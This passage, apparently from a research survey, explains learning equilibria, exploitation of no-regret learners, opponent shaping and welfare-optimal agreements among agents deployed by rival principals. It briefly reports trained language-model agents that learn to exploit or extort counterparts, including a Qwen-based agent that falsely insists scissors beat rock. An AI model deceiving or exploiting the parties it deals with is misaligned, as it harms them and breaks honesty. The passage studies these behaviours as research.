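3. If one agent departs from this plan at any point, the other stops pursuing its own reward and tries only to minimise the deviator's.

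Punishment is difficult if the deviation comes early, because the punisher may not yet know which actions hurt the deviator. The punisher assumes that any combination of actions it has not seen would give the deviator the lowest possible payoff, and it plays the mix of actions that would be most damaging under that assumption. Either the deviator does badly or an unfamiliar combination comes up, in which case the punisher corrects its assumption about that combination. There are only k² combinations, so soon none are unfamiliar. In the long run, the deviator gets no more than it could have guaranteed itself against a hostile opponent, and the equilibrium it abandoned would have given it at least that much.

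"Efficient" refers to speed. For any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, there must be a number of rounds T after which, except with probability δ, each agent averages within ε of its equilibrium payoff and a deviator has gained at most ε. T must be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and k. Brafman and Tennenholtz include this condition because a deviation that brings a gain now and a loss only after an exponential number of rounds is hardly irrational. T can still be very large. For a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs shifted to run from 0 to 3 and a tolerance of 0.1, their proof considers blocks of more than 370 million rounds. That is a loose worst-case bound, and in this game a punisher only needs to defect.

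Agents that are efficient in this sense can still do badly for their principals. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents explore for four rounds, which yield −1, −3, 0 and −2 for agent 1 and −1, 0, −3 and −2 for agent 2. They then compute the single-round game's only Nash equilibrium, mutual defection, and each gets −2 in every later round, compared with an average of −1.5 while exploring. Brafman and Tennenholtz also construct a version that aims for the highest total payoff and lets agents pay each other, which leads to cooperation in this game.

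The original algorithm's punishment never ends, so a single malfunction could permanently ruin the relationship. To prevent this, *Robust Learning Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2012) requires algorithms that recover even if agents fail to follow them for some finite time.

### When agents cannot see each other's payoffs

Perfect monitoring is a strong assumption for commercial agents, which may see a rival's prices but not its profits. Brafman and Tennenholtz show that without it an efficient learning equilibrium may not exist. Their proof uses two games that look the same to player 1:

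| Actions | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets in game A | Player 2 gets in game B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play their first action | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Player 1 plays first, player 2 second | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| Player 1 plays second, player 2 first | 5 | −100 | 11 |
| Both play their second action | 1 | 500 | 10 |

In game A, player 2 does better with its second action whatever player 1 does, so in the only equilibrium both play their second action. In game B, player 2 does better with its first action, and in the only equilibrium both play their first. If the real game is B but player 2's principal deploys an agent that behaves as if the game were A, player 1's agent cannot tell the difference and has to play its second action, the right response in game A. Player 2 then gets 10 instead of 9, and player 1 gets 1 instead of 6.

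Shah and Marden apply a similar trick to agents that see only their own actions and payoffs. They prove that no algorithm for such agents can both lead copies of itself to the highest total payoff in every game of a broad class and leave no principal with a reason to switch. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, the deviating principal keeps the same algorithm but distorts the payoffs it receives, so that 0.2 becomes 0.01, 0.5 becomes 0.02 and 0.8 becomes 0.9. The total payoff then appears to be 0.02 + 0.5 = 0.52 if both agents cooperate and 0.9 + 0 = 0.9 if only the deviator defects. An algorithm that maximises the total therefore leads both agents to the second outcome, where the deviator's real payoff is 0.8 instead of the 0.5 it would get from mutual cooperation.

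The proof depends on the algorithm having to work in games that are not known in advance. If both principals know that they are in this Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can infer the other's move from its own payoff and play tit-for-tat, and the distortion no longer works. The distortion also fails if the agents always receive identical payoffs. For such games, Brafman and Tennenholtz give an efficient learning equilibrium in which agents see only their own actions and payoffs. The agents play at random long enough to try every combination of actions, then repeat whichever action first brought the highest payoff.

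### Foolproof Cooperative Learning

Jacq, Perolat and colleagues (2020), in *Foolproof Cooperative Learning*, designed an algorithm of that name (FCL) that leads to cooperation in games where the situation changes as the agents act, such as moving around a grid. The agents play the game in stages and start again from the beginning after each one. Every FCL agent learns three kinds of estimate: what each action is worth if everybody works for the highest total reward, how far the others could push down a given player's reward, and how much that player could gain by defecting. It uses them as follows:

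1. At times set by a schedule that all agents share, it explores by acting at random. Because of the shared schedule, no agent mistakes exploration for defection.
2. Otherwise it follows the plan with the highest total reward. The agents rotate their roles from stage to stage, so that all of them average the same.
3. If player j departs from the plan outside exploration, the others retaliate for Kⱼ stages.

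The number of stages is

Kⱼ = (V_d − V_c) / (V_c − V_r), rounded up

V_c is what player j gets by cooperating, V_d what it gets by defecting while the others cooperate, and V_r the most it can get while they retaliate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma these are −1, 0 and −2, so K is 1. One defection followed by one stage of retaliation averages −1, the same as cooperation. A second stage of retaliation lowers the average to −1.33, and Jacq and colleagues found that adding it made the agents noticeably more robust to selfish learners.

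Rotating roles matters when the best plan favors one agent over the other. In one variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma, when one agent defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets −3. FCL agents that take turns defecting average 3.5 each, compared with −1 each if both always cooperated.

Jacq and colleagues prove that FCL is a learning equilibrium for repeated symmetric games, in which swapping players' positions only swaps their payoffs. The proof covers a deviator that hides part of the game by never taking certain actions. The other agents then learn to cooperate and retaliate within the part they have seen. The deviator gains nothing by hiding, because it can expect at most the cooperative reward for that part, which is no higher than the cooperative reward for the whole game.

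In the experiments, an FCL agent faced either another FCL agent or one of two standard selfish learners, Q-learning and policy gradient. In one of the four grid games, a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player had a private goal worth 100, and a shared goal was worth 100 to whoever reached it. The game restarted as soon as anyone scored, so a player could leave the other with nothing. In the grid games, averaged over 20 runs, neither selfish learner ended up scoring more against FCL than a second FCL agent did.

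In another game, three players can each share a cake, rob it or poison it. Each gets a third if all share, while a lone robber gets half. If the other two then poison the next cake, the robber gets nothing from it at best, so it averages at most a quarter over the two cakes, less than the third it would get by sharing. A Q-learning agent learned to share when it played against two FCL agents.

These experiments test the equilibrium only lightly, since neither selfish learner was designed to exploit FCL. The theorem is stronger evidence, but its conditions are demanding. All agents must see one another's actions and rewards, only one may deviate at a time, and they need a common exploration schedule. Principals who design their agents separately would have to agree on that schedule beforehand. Symmetry also matters, since Jacq and colleagues note that some asymmetric congestion games have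 no learning equilibrium.

### Which alternatives count

Whether a profile is a learning equilibrium depends on which agents are in the sets Σ₁ and Σ₂. In the ten-round game, a pair of tit-for-tat agents stopped being an equilibrium once the principals could also choose an agent that defected in the last round.

In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) simulated two firms that each deployed a Q-learning agent to set prices. Each firm chose how fast its agent learned, how often it explored and how much weight it gave to future profits, with 1,000 combinations of settings available. The researchers ran all million pairings 40 times each, for 40,000 rounds per run. In the only equilibrium, both firms chose the same settings, and prices ended up only slightly above the competitive level. The highly collusive pairings were all asymmetric,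 and Carissimo and colleagues argue that firms would have to choose such settings jointly. The firms earn less in this equilibrium than they would by colluding, but their customers benefit. The simulations don't show whether it would still be an equilibrium if a firm could deploy something other than Q-learning.

Other researchers deliberately limit the alternatives that a player can consider. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) defines an "adoption equilibrium", in which no player would gain by switching to a strategy that guarantees low regret. This is a reasonable model of people deciding whether to use an AI agent or set prices themselves, but it is a weaker test, because a strategy profile can pass even if a player would gain by switching to a more sophisticated agent.

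### Losses along the way

Long-run averages ignore anything that happens in a finite period. An agent that loses 100 in each of its first million rounds and gets −1 in every later round has a long-run average of −1, but its principal may go bankrupt long before the losses shrink. Clifton and Riché found a milder case over 4,000 steps. In equilibrium, a principal that deployed an agent built to punish defection averaged −1.23, while its counterpart, which sometimes deployed an exploiter, averaged −1.08. When the games ran longer, the same agents converged to mutual cooperation.

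*Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can change when early profits count. Two firms play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means charging a high price. Each firm chooses only how fast its agent learns, and the agent gradually shifts towards whichever price currently earns more. Both agents always end up charging the low price, so all learning speeds give the same long-run average profit, and by that measure every pair of speeds is a learning equilibrium.

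If the firms instead value profits along the way, with earlier profits counting for more, the result depends on whether undercutting gains more against a high-price rival or a low-price one. When it gains at least as much against a high-price rival, each firm wants its agent to learn faster whatever the other firm does, so there is no equilibrium unless something limits the learning speed. The standard payoffs used here meet this condition because undercutting always gains one point.

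The opposite case, where undercutting gains more against a low-price rival, can favour slow learning. In one example, the gain is 1 against a high-price rival and 2 against a low-price one. If one firm's agent drops its price quickly, undercutting becomes more attractive to the rival's agent, which then drops its own price faster. As the first agent's probability of charging the high price falls from 0.9 to 0, the rival's rate of adjustment rises from 0.55 to 1. If the rival's learning speed is 1, the first firm does best with a speed of about 0.91. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that for a range of such payoffs there is an equilibrium in which both firms choose moderate speeds and keep prices high for longer.

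### Conflict that is stable

A profile can be a learning equilibrium and still leave the principals in conflict. The simplest example is the pair of always-defect agents from the ten-round game, since no algorithm can average more than −2 against either. Clifton and Riché therefore also require that a profile maximise some measure of the principals' joint welfare.

Unequal arrangements can also be stable. Suppose agent 1 defects in every third round while agent 2 always cooperates, and each responds to any departure by defecting forever. Agent 1 averages −0.67 and agent 2 averages −1.67. Both averages are above −2, so neither principal gains by deploying a different agent. The same is true if the agents' roles are reversed.

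Suppose each principal deploys its agent from the equilibrium that favours it. The two agents cooperate for two rounds. In the third round both defect, each expecting the other to cooperate. Each treats the other's defection as a violation and defects from then on. Both principals therefore average −2, even though each chose an agent from a learning equilibrium.

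## Learners that a counterpart can steer

Learning equilibrium is a yes-or-no test. If a profile fails it, a principal will also want to know how much a rival could gain by deploying an agent built to take advantage of the principal's learner, and how much the principal would lose. These two amounts are the learner's *exploitability*.

Suppose principal 2 deploys the learner σ₂ and expects principal 1 to deploy σ₁. Principal 1 knows how σ₂ works and instead deploys σ₁′, the algorithm that earns the most against it. Then

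gain = V₁(σ₁′, σ₂) − V₁(σ₁, σ₂)

loss = V₂(σ₁, σ₂) − V₂(σ₁′, σ₂)

The two amounts can differ widely. If both principals are expected to deploy agents that always cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a principal that switches to one that always defects gains 1, and the other loses 2. The other principal can also gain, as it did when principal 1's switch to tit-for-tat led a selfish learner to cooperate. A learner that a counterpart can steer is therefore not always bad for its principal.

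### Learning without regret

Much of the theory of steering concerns learners that keep their *regret* low. Regret compares what an agent earned with what the best single action would have earned against the same moves by its counterpart:

Regret(T) = max over actions a of the sum, for t = 1 to T, of u(a, bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ)

Here aₜ is the agent's action in round t, bₜ is its counterpart's, and u is the agent's payoff. A *no-regret* learner is one whose regret per round shrinks to zero as T grows, whatever the counterpart does. Multiplicative Weights, a well-known example, gives each action a weight, raises the weights of actions that would have given high payoffs, and picks each action with probability proportional to its weight. It belongs to the Follow the Regularized Leader family, whose members play the mix of actions that would have done best so far, subject to a penalty on lopsided mixes.

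Because regret is calculated against the same moves by the counterpart, it does not account for how an agent's actions affect those moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, defecting earns one point more than cooperating in any round, so an agent's regret equals the number of times it has cooperated. Two tit-for-tat agents that cooperate forever each have a regret of one point per round, although no other algorithm would have earned more against tit-for-tat. A no-regret learner has to stop cooperating almost entirely, so it is safe from exploitation in this game but does not help avoid conflict.

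### Securing the advantage of moving first

In other games, a counterpart can steer a no-regret learner for its own benefit. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove that this counterpart, which they call the *optimizer*, can get an average payoff as close as it likes to the game's *Stackelberg value*. This is the most a player could get by publicly committing to a mix of actions and letting the other side choose its best reply.

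Suppose a supplier repeatedly deals with a customer whose purchasing agent is a no-regret learner. The supplier's payoff comes first:

| | Customer orders a lot | Customer orders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier takes care** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Supplier cuts corners** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The supplier earns one point more by cutting corners, whatever the customer does. In the only Nash equilibrium, the supplier cuts corners, the customer orders little, and each gets 1 point.

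Suppose the supplier takes care in a random 51% of rounds. A large order then earns the customer 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 on average, and a small one earns 1. If the purchasing agent kept placing small orders in a tenth of the rounds, its regret would stay at about 0.002 per round, so a no-regret learner has to place large orders nearly all the time. The supplier then averages 2 × 0.51 + 3 × 0.49 = 2.49. It can approach 2.5, the Stackelberg value, by moving closer to 50%. If it took care in less than 50% of rounds, the agent would learn to place small orders.

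The supplier needs to know the customer's payoffs, but it doesn't need to know which no-regret algorithm the customer uses or to watch the orders. The theorem also assumes that the learner has no redundant actions. An action is redundant if some alternative does at least as well for the learner no matter what the optimizer does.

The supplier gains 1.49 and the customer gains 0.02 relative to the Nash equilibrium. But the customer loses 0.98, nearly half its payoff, compared with facing a supplier that always takes care.

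A supplier that does not know the customer's payoffs can try to infer them from how the customer's agent responds. Brown and colleagues show that in one game, an optimizer needs a number of rounds exponential in the number of actions to do this against learners like Multiplicative Weights, but only a polynomial number against learners with no swap regret. A stronger guarantee, such as no swap regret, can therefore make an agent's payoffs easier to infer.

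### Changing course halfway through

The supplier cannot get more than 2.5 per round in the long run, because the customer has only two actions. With two actions, every no-regret learner also has no swap regret, which means that no rule such as "whenever you played Left, play Right instead" would have earned the learner noticeably more.

Deng and colleagues prove that an optimizer never gets more than its Stackelberg value against a learner with no swap regret, however many actions the learner has. In the rounds where the learner plays any given action, that action must be close to a best reply to the optimizer's average mix over those rounds, since otherwise the learner would have done better by switching to another action in them. The optimizer therefore does no better in those rounds than it could have done by committing to that mix.

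With three actions, a learner that merely has no regret can concede more. This is Deng and colleagues' example with one payoff rounded, and the optimizer's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0 because the optimizer gets more than 0 only if the learner plays Right while the optimizer plays Bottom more than half the time. Against such a mix, the learner would do better with Middle.

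Suppose, however, that the learner always plays the action with the best total so far, as Multiplicative Weights roughly does. Over 1,000 rounds, the optimizer proceeds as follows:

1. It plays Top for 500 rounds. Left would by then have earned the learner 50 in total, Right 0 and Middle −500. The learner plays Left, and the optimizer gets 0.
2. It switches to Bottom. Left's total drops by one per round and falls to Right's level after 50 rounds.
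3. It keeps playing Bottom. Middle is now the best reply, but its total has so much ground to make up that it reaches 0 only in the final round. The learner therefore plays Right for about 450 rounds, each of which pays the optimizer 2.

The optimizer collects about 900, or 0.9 per round. The learner ends with 0 and has no regret, since no single action played in every round would have earned it more. But it would have earned 450 more by playing Middle whenever it played Right, so its swap regret is large.

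*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) describes a 2018 result in which a seller changes the auction over time and takes the entire value of the goods from a bidder that learns in this way, so the bidder's principal gains nothing.

### Dominated algorithms

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues ask which algorithm a principal should choose if it must commit to one before knowing its counterpart's payoffs. The counterpart sees the algorithm and plays the sequence of actions that suits it best. One algorithm *Pareto-dominates* another if the principal does at least as well with it whatever the counterpart's payoffs are, and clearly better for some of them. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other dominates it. The term here applies to algorithms rather than outcomes, and takes only the learner's own payoff into account.

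Multiplicative Weights and other standard versions of Follow the Regularized Leader are provably dominated in large classes of games. In such a game, some other algorithm is never noticeably worse in the long run and is sometimes much better, so a principal facing a counterpart that can study its agent has no long-run reason to deploy the dominated one. Any algorithm with no swap regret is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other algorithm dominates it.

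The proof treats each algorithm as a menu from which the counterpart picks the item it likes best. Each item specifies how often each pair of the two sides' actions occurs in the long run. All algorithms with no swap regret have the same menu, so a principal can choose among them on other grounds, such as speed.

A Pareto-optimal algorithm can still do worse than another algorithm against some counterparts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a learner with no swap regret learns to defect. It averages −2 against a selfish optimizer, while tit-for-tat would average −1 by making cooperation worthwhile for the optimizer. But against a counterpart that simply likes to cooperate, the defecting learner averages 0 and tit-for-tat averages −1. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also point to contracting problems in which both sides benefit if the learner can be manipulated. They suggest that a principal with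 a good guess about its counterpart's payoffs start from the no-swap-regret menu and add items that would help it against that counterpart.

A learner with no swap regret is a sensible default against exploitation for a principal that knows nothing about the other side. A principal that expects something like a Prisoner's Dilemma against a responsive counterpart should instead want an agent that can give up an immediate gain to influence the counterpart's later choices.

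### Shaping how the other side learns

A learning agent can steer its counterpart through *opponent shaping*, in which it chooses its own updates partly for their effect on what the counterpart learns. The best-known early method is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and V₂(θ₁, θ₂) now stand for the payoffs that these policies yield. A *naive* learner adjusts θ₁ in the direction that most increases V₁ and treats θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent expects its counterpart to take a naive step of its own, and tries to increase the payoff it will get after that step:

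V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η∇₂V₂)

∇₂V₂ is the direction in which a change in θ₂ most increases V₂. The number η is the learning rate that the LOLA agent assumes its counterpart has. For small η, the resulting update is approximately a sum of three terms:

∇₁V₁ + η(∇₂V₂)(∇₂∇₁V₁) + η(∇₂V₁)(∇₁∇₂V₂)

*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) uses an ultimatum game to show what each term does. The proposer offers a fair split of $10, with $5 each, with probability f, and otherwise offers an unfair split, keeping $8 and leaving $2 for the responder. The responder always accepts a fair offer and accepts an unfair one with probability a. The responder's expected payoff is 5f + 2(1 − f)a, and the proposer's is 5f + 8(1 − f)a.

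Suppose the responder uses LOLA, f and a are both one half, η is 0.1, and the two probabilities are themselves the parameters. The responder's update for a then consists of:

- A naive term of +1. Accepting $2 is better than getting nothing, so the responder has an immediate reason to accept more often.
- An anticipation term of −0.2. The proposer is about to raise f by 0.1, so unfair offers will become rarer and accepting them will matter a little less.
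- A shaping term of −3.2. Raising a would make the proposer's next step less fair, at a rate of 0.8 in f for each unit of a, and each unit of f is worth $4 to the responder.

The sum is −2.4, so the responder becomes less willing to accept unfair offers, which gives the proposer a reason to make fair ones. A naive responder would learn to accept every offer, and the proposer would learn to keep $8.

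For the same reason, two LOLA agents can learn something like tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where naive learners end up defecting. But a LOLA agent must know or estimate its counterpart's parameters, payoffs and learning rule.

### Principals who choose between shapers

Because η is only an assumption, a principal can choose any value for it. A high value makes its agent act as if the counterpart will respond strongly. One might fear an arms race in which each principal tries to outwit the other by setting a higher η.

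Hutter tested this by treating η as part of the principal's move in the learning game. The principals could also choose between LOLA and Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), a variant that reduces the shaping term when it might cause trouble. The agents repeatedly played a one-round game and updated their parameters after each round. Each could predict how the other would act towards it, which allowed policies such as "cooperate if I predict that you will". After 1,000 updates, the principals received the payoffs of a final round.

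In the Prisoner's Dilemma, principals looking after their own interests would have ended up with cooperation rather than an arms race, because a moderate η was close to the best choice against every alternative. Mutual cooperation gave each agent 30, and mutual defection gave each 10. Two LOLA agents with an η of 3 scored 29.8 each, while two with an η of 30 scored only 23.9. When one agent used an η of 3 and the other an η of 1, they scored 29.4 and 29.6 respectively, a difference within the margin of error. Very low values of η brought back mutual defection.

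The results were much worse in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Both get 30 if they swerve and −30 if they crash. If only one swerves, it gets 0 and the other gets 40. The table shows what a principal's LOLA agent earned on average:

| | Other's η is 1 | Other's η is 3 | Other's η is 10 | Other's η is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Own η is 1** | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
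| **Own η is 3** | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| **Own η is 10** | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
| **Own η is 30** | 0.4 | 1.2 | 29.4 | 19.7 |

Again, raising η helps a principal only up to a point. If one principal's agent uses η = 3, the other principal also does best with η = 3. But each then gets about 21, compared with 30 if both agents swerved. When Hutter used the three-term approximation instead of the exact calculation, agents with a high η could end up crashing because each expected the other to swerve.

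Choosing between LOLA and SOS can be a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the "tandem game", agent 1 picks a number x, agent 2 picks a number y, and their payoffs are −(x + y)² + 2x and −(x + y)² + 2y. Each would like to pick a high number while the other picks a low one. Two SOS agents settle where x + y = 1, which gives a joint payoff of 0. With an η of 0.1, two LOLA agents settle where x + y is about 1.31, which gives a joint payoff of −0.82. But a LOLA agent earns more than an SOS agent would, whichever type it faces, so Hutter expects competing principals to choose LOLA.

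This study compared only a few agents, all of which learned at the same actual rate. Although there was no arms race in η, one could still arise in some other feature of the design.

### When both agents try to lead

*The Danger Of Arrogance* (Levi, Lu and colleagues, 2024) explains why shapers crash in Chicken. It shows that LOLA and several related methods approximate a Stackelberg strategy. A Stackelberg player picks the x that maximises R(x, y\*(x)), where R is its payoff and y\*(x) is its counterpart's best reply to x. Replacing both the best reply and the maximisation with single steps of gradient ascent gives the exact form of LOLA. A LOLA agent therefore acts like a leader whose counterpart will follow.

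If both agents try to lead, neither follows. In the version of Chicken that Levi and colleagues use, an agent that goes straight expects the other to swerve, which would give it a payoff of 1. If both go straight, each gets −100. Two leaders do no harm in a Stag Hunt, where each leads the other toward the same equilibrium. The danger arises when the leaders' strategies do not together form a Nash equilibrium.

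Their remedy keeps the assumption that the counterpart will follow but changes what the leader maximises. The leader can maximise a *welfare function*, a formula that combines both agents' payoffs, instead of its own payoff. An egalitarian welfare function, for instance, is the lower of the two payoffs. Levi and colleagues call the resulting strategy a *welfare equilibrium* strategy.

In the tandem game, with numbers limited to between −2 and 3, two leaders that maximise their own payoffs both pick 3 and get −30 each. If one switches to the egalitarian function, it gets −11.24 and the other gets −6.24. If both switch, each gets 0. Each leader does better by switching, whatever the other does, so in this case a selfish principal should choose an agent that is not purely selfish.

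This seems to contradict Hutter's finding that the pushier agent did better in the same game. The results probably differ because Hutter's LOLA agents looked only a small step ahead and overreached slightly, while full leaders go all the way to 3, where overreaching loses more than it can gain.

Levi and colleagues found no single welfare function that works well in every game they examined, so they built an algorithm that tries several and keeps whichever earns its principal the most. In Chicken, it learned to maximise its own payoff against a naive learner. When it played a copy of itself, it learned to maximise a mixture of welfare functions, which avoided the crash. It needed many practice episodes with the same counterpart, each starting afresh, and few deployed agents would get that opportunity.

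### Shaping among language models

The computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models. Later methods, such as M-FOS in 2022 and SHAPER soon after, train an agent by trial and error to shape its counterparts' learning over many of their updates. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapts this approach to language models.

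The experiment used two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. One copy, the naive learner, updated its weights after every episode of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes, so its reward depended on how the naive learner had changed in the meantime. The shaper received only the previous move and a running count of past outcomes, and had no access to the naive learner's weights.

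Two naive learners ended up defecting in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and earned 1.00 each per round. When a naive learner played against a shaper, it earned 0.10 and the shaper earned 3.96. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while to keep the other cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further. In Chicken, the shaper earned 2.98 and its counterpart 1.01, compared with 2.00 each without shaping. In a Stag Hunt, shaping raised each agent's earnings from 1.30 to 3.96.

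The naive learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma did worse than if it had always defected. A true no-regret learner could not have kept cooperating with a defector, so the protection that theory gives no-regret learners does not extend to a language model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Garcia Segura and colleagues warn that models that train on data from their interactions could be vulnerable. Composer is such a model, since it learns from its users' reactions every few hours. However, the evidence behind the warning comes from one small model that could only choose between two actions and could not negotiate.

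Freezing an agent's weights does not remove the risk. Weis and colleagues froze one of their sequence models that had learned to adapt within a run of 100 rounds, then trained a second model against it. The second model learned *extortion*, making cooperation the frozen model's best option while keeping the larger share of the rewards.

When two extortionate models then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Models that trained from the start against a mixture of fixed policies and other learners also learned to cooperate. But they defected if they met only other learners or were told at the outset whom they faced. In these experiments, the same adaptability that made the models exploitable also led them to cooperate.

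*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that can also talk. In each round of the game, two agents divide ten coins. A private draw of rock, paper or scissors determines which agent values each coin at 10 and which at 1. Each agent sends one message and then states how many coins it wants. The best joint plan is to be honest and give all the coins to the agent that values them more, which earns each agent an average of 50 per round.

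Ordinary reinforcement learning made every model tested greedy. An agent built on Qwen 2.5 7B also learned to exploit a much larger model, a frozen GPT-OSS-120B running with little reasoning, and sometimes did so by insisting that scissors beat rock.

To train agents that resist this, Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment, a cheaper descendant of LOLA. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turned out for an agent than the agent's average in that situation. Ordinary training reinforces actions in proportion to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment adds a term, so that the weight on agent 1's action in round t becomes

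A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × (discounted sum of A₁ over earlier rounds)

A₁ and A₂ are the two agents' advantages, γ is a discount factor and β sets the strength of the new term. Suppose a generous offer has an advantage of −0.5 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2, and β and γ are both 1. If agent 1's earlier advantages total +2, the weight is −0.5 + 1 × 2 = 1.5, and training encourages generosity. If they total −2, the weight is −2.5, and training discourages it. Agent 1 therefore learns to help its counterpart when its own earlier results have been good and to stop when they have been bad.

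The results also show that a greedy agent can gain little while its counterpart loses a lot, so gain and loss need separate measurement. Two agents trained to maximise joint reward earned 49.9 each. A greedy agent paired with one of them earned 50.6, a gain of 0.7, while the cooperator earned 17.5, a loss of 32.4. Two Advantage Alignment agents earned 41.6 each. A greedy agent earned only 30.0 against one of them, so its principal would have done better to deploy Advantage Alignment too. Piche and colleagues also trained a new selfish agent against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, and the new agent learned to cooperate.

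The method is not yet dependable. Two of eight training runs produced greedy agents, and all three attempts with a different model, Olmo 3 7B, failed. Training also requires access to the other agent's advantages, although the finished agent does not need them.

### A shaper that needs only its own experience

In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to produce an update rule for shaping instead of designing one by hand. The result, called DUOS, uses only its own payoffs and the moves it has observed, not its counterpart's parameters, policy or payoffs. A principal therefore cannot protect a naive learner from shaping just by keeping those secret.

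In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, DUOS brought a naive learner to cooperate in 92.9% of rounds while cooperating in only 16.4% itself. This result depended more on how DUOS changed its policy during play than on its final policy. In replays where DUOS used its final policy from the start, the naive learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds. Two DUOS learners cooperated almost completely with each other, even when their rules came from separate training runs.

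Lee and colleagues also reduced DUOS's exploitability. They repeatedly froze the rule, trained an exploiter against it, and added the exploiter to the opponents in the next round of training. After six rounds, DUOS's exploitability had fallen from 0.376 to 0.144 in Matching Pennies, a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Clifton and Riché had built a similar exploiter against a learning version of tit-for-tat.

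Chicken remained a problem in a tournament among shapers. M-FOS and SHAPER went straight, DUOS did not yield to them, and most of these encounters ended in crashes. Lee and colleagues suggest that M-FOS and SHAPER had learned mainly to exploit because they had trained only against naive learners, which give way. Both also scored poorly against copies of themselves.

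## Agents that pursue joint welfare and punish departures from it

The shapers that crash in Chicken each push for the outcome that suits their own principal best. Principals could avoid such crashes by agreeing, before they deploy anything, on what their agents should jointly aim for and how an agent should respond if its counterpart aims for something else. Clifton and Riché propose that the agreed agents should form a *welfare-optimal learning equilibrium*. This is an agent profile that meets two conditions:

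1. It is a learning equilibrium, so neither principal gains by deploying a different agent.
2. It maximises a welfare function, written w(σ₁, σ₂). In their experiments, Clifton and Riché use the sum of the principals' payoffs, V₁ + V₂.

In the endlessly repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the two agents' payoffs add up to −2 per round if both cooperate, −3 if one defects and −4 if both defect. Two tit-for-tat agents meet both conditions, because their strategies are stable and give the highest total. Always defecting is stable but gives the lowest total, while two agents that always cooperate get the highest total but are not stable. The unequal arrangement in which agent 1 defects in every third round is also stable, but its total averages only −2.33 per round.

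For some games and welfare functions, no profile meets both conditions. Suppose the plan with the highest total payoff gives one principal 10 and the other 0, but each could get 3 whatever the other did. The second principal would gain by deploying an agent that ignored the plan, so the two would need side payments or a different welfare function.

### The case for an agreement

The argument that rational principals would prefer such a profile starts from the premise that each principal will deploy whichever agent best serves its own interests. The agreed agents therefore have to form a learning equilibrium, unless something else stops the principals from switching.

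Most repeated games have many learning equilibria, so stability alone does not determine which one to choose. If principals choose separately, their agents may treat each other's normal behaviour as a violation.

The next premise is that principals can agree on how to choose between outcomes before they know what game their agents will play. A welfare function makes this possible because it ranks the outcomes of any game. For example, principals can agree to maximise the sum of payoffs even if their agents discover those payoffs only after deployment. But this premise is the most likely to fail in practice, because rivals would have to negotiate over the design of their agents.

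If agents could learn to cooperate with anybody, the negotiation would be unnecessary. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proves that no learning algorithm can do this reliably if its partners also adapt. One of its proofs uses a partner that acts at random until the learner has kept to a single strategy for long enough, and the required time keeps growing. A learner that keeps adjusting sees only random behaviour and, with N actions, averages a reward of about 1/N, although cooperation would have yielded 1. Pedersen and Crandall (2026) still describe adapting to unknown partners with partly opposed aims as an unsolved problem.

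Finally, every principal must expect to do better with the agreement than without it. Maximising the total payoff does not guarantee this, as in the plan with payoffs of 10 and 0. If all these premises hold, each principal gains by joining the agreement and none gains by secretly leaving it. The principals still have to agree on which welfare function to use.

### Learning tit-for-tat

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one of the two moves is plainly the cooperative one, so tit-for-tat can copy its counterpart's last move. In a game that the agents are still learning, no moves are marked as cooperative, and even a cooperative agent makes harmful moves while it explores. Clifton and Riché therefore designed *learning tit-for-tat* (L-TFT), which checks whether its counterpart is learning as a cooperative agent would.

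Each agent sees the situation, both actions and both rewards, but not the other's policy. From this record it keeps four things up to date:

- a cooperative policy, which it trains on the sum of the two rewards, R₁ + R₂
- a punishment policy, which it trains on the negative of its counterpart's reward, −Rⱼ, and which in the Prisoner's Dilemma amounts to defecting
- an estimate of the policy its counterpart would have by now if it had been learning to maximise the sum
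- an estimate of its counterpart's policy that assumes nothing about its aims and simply fits its recent actions

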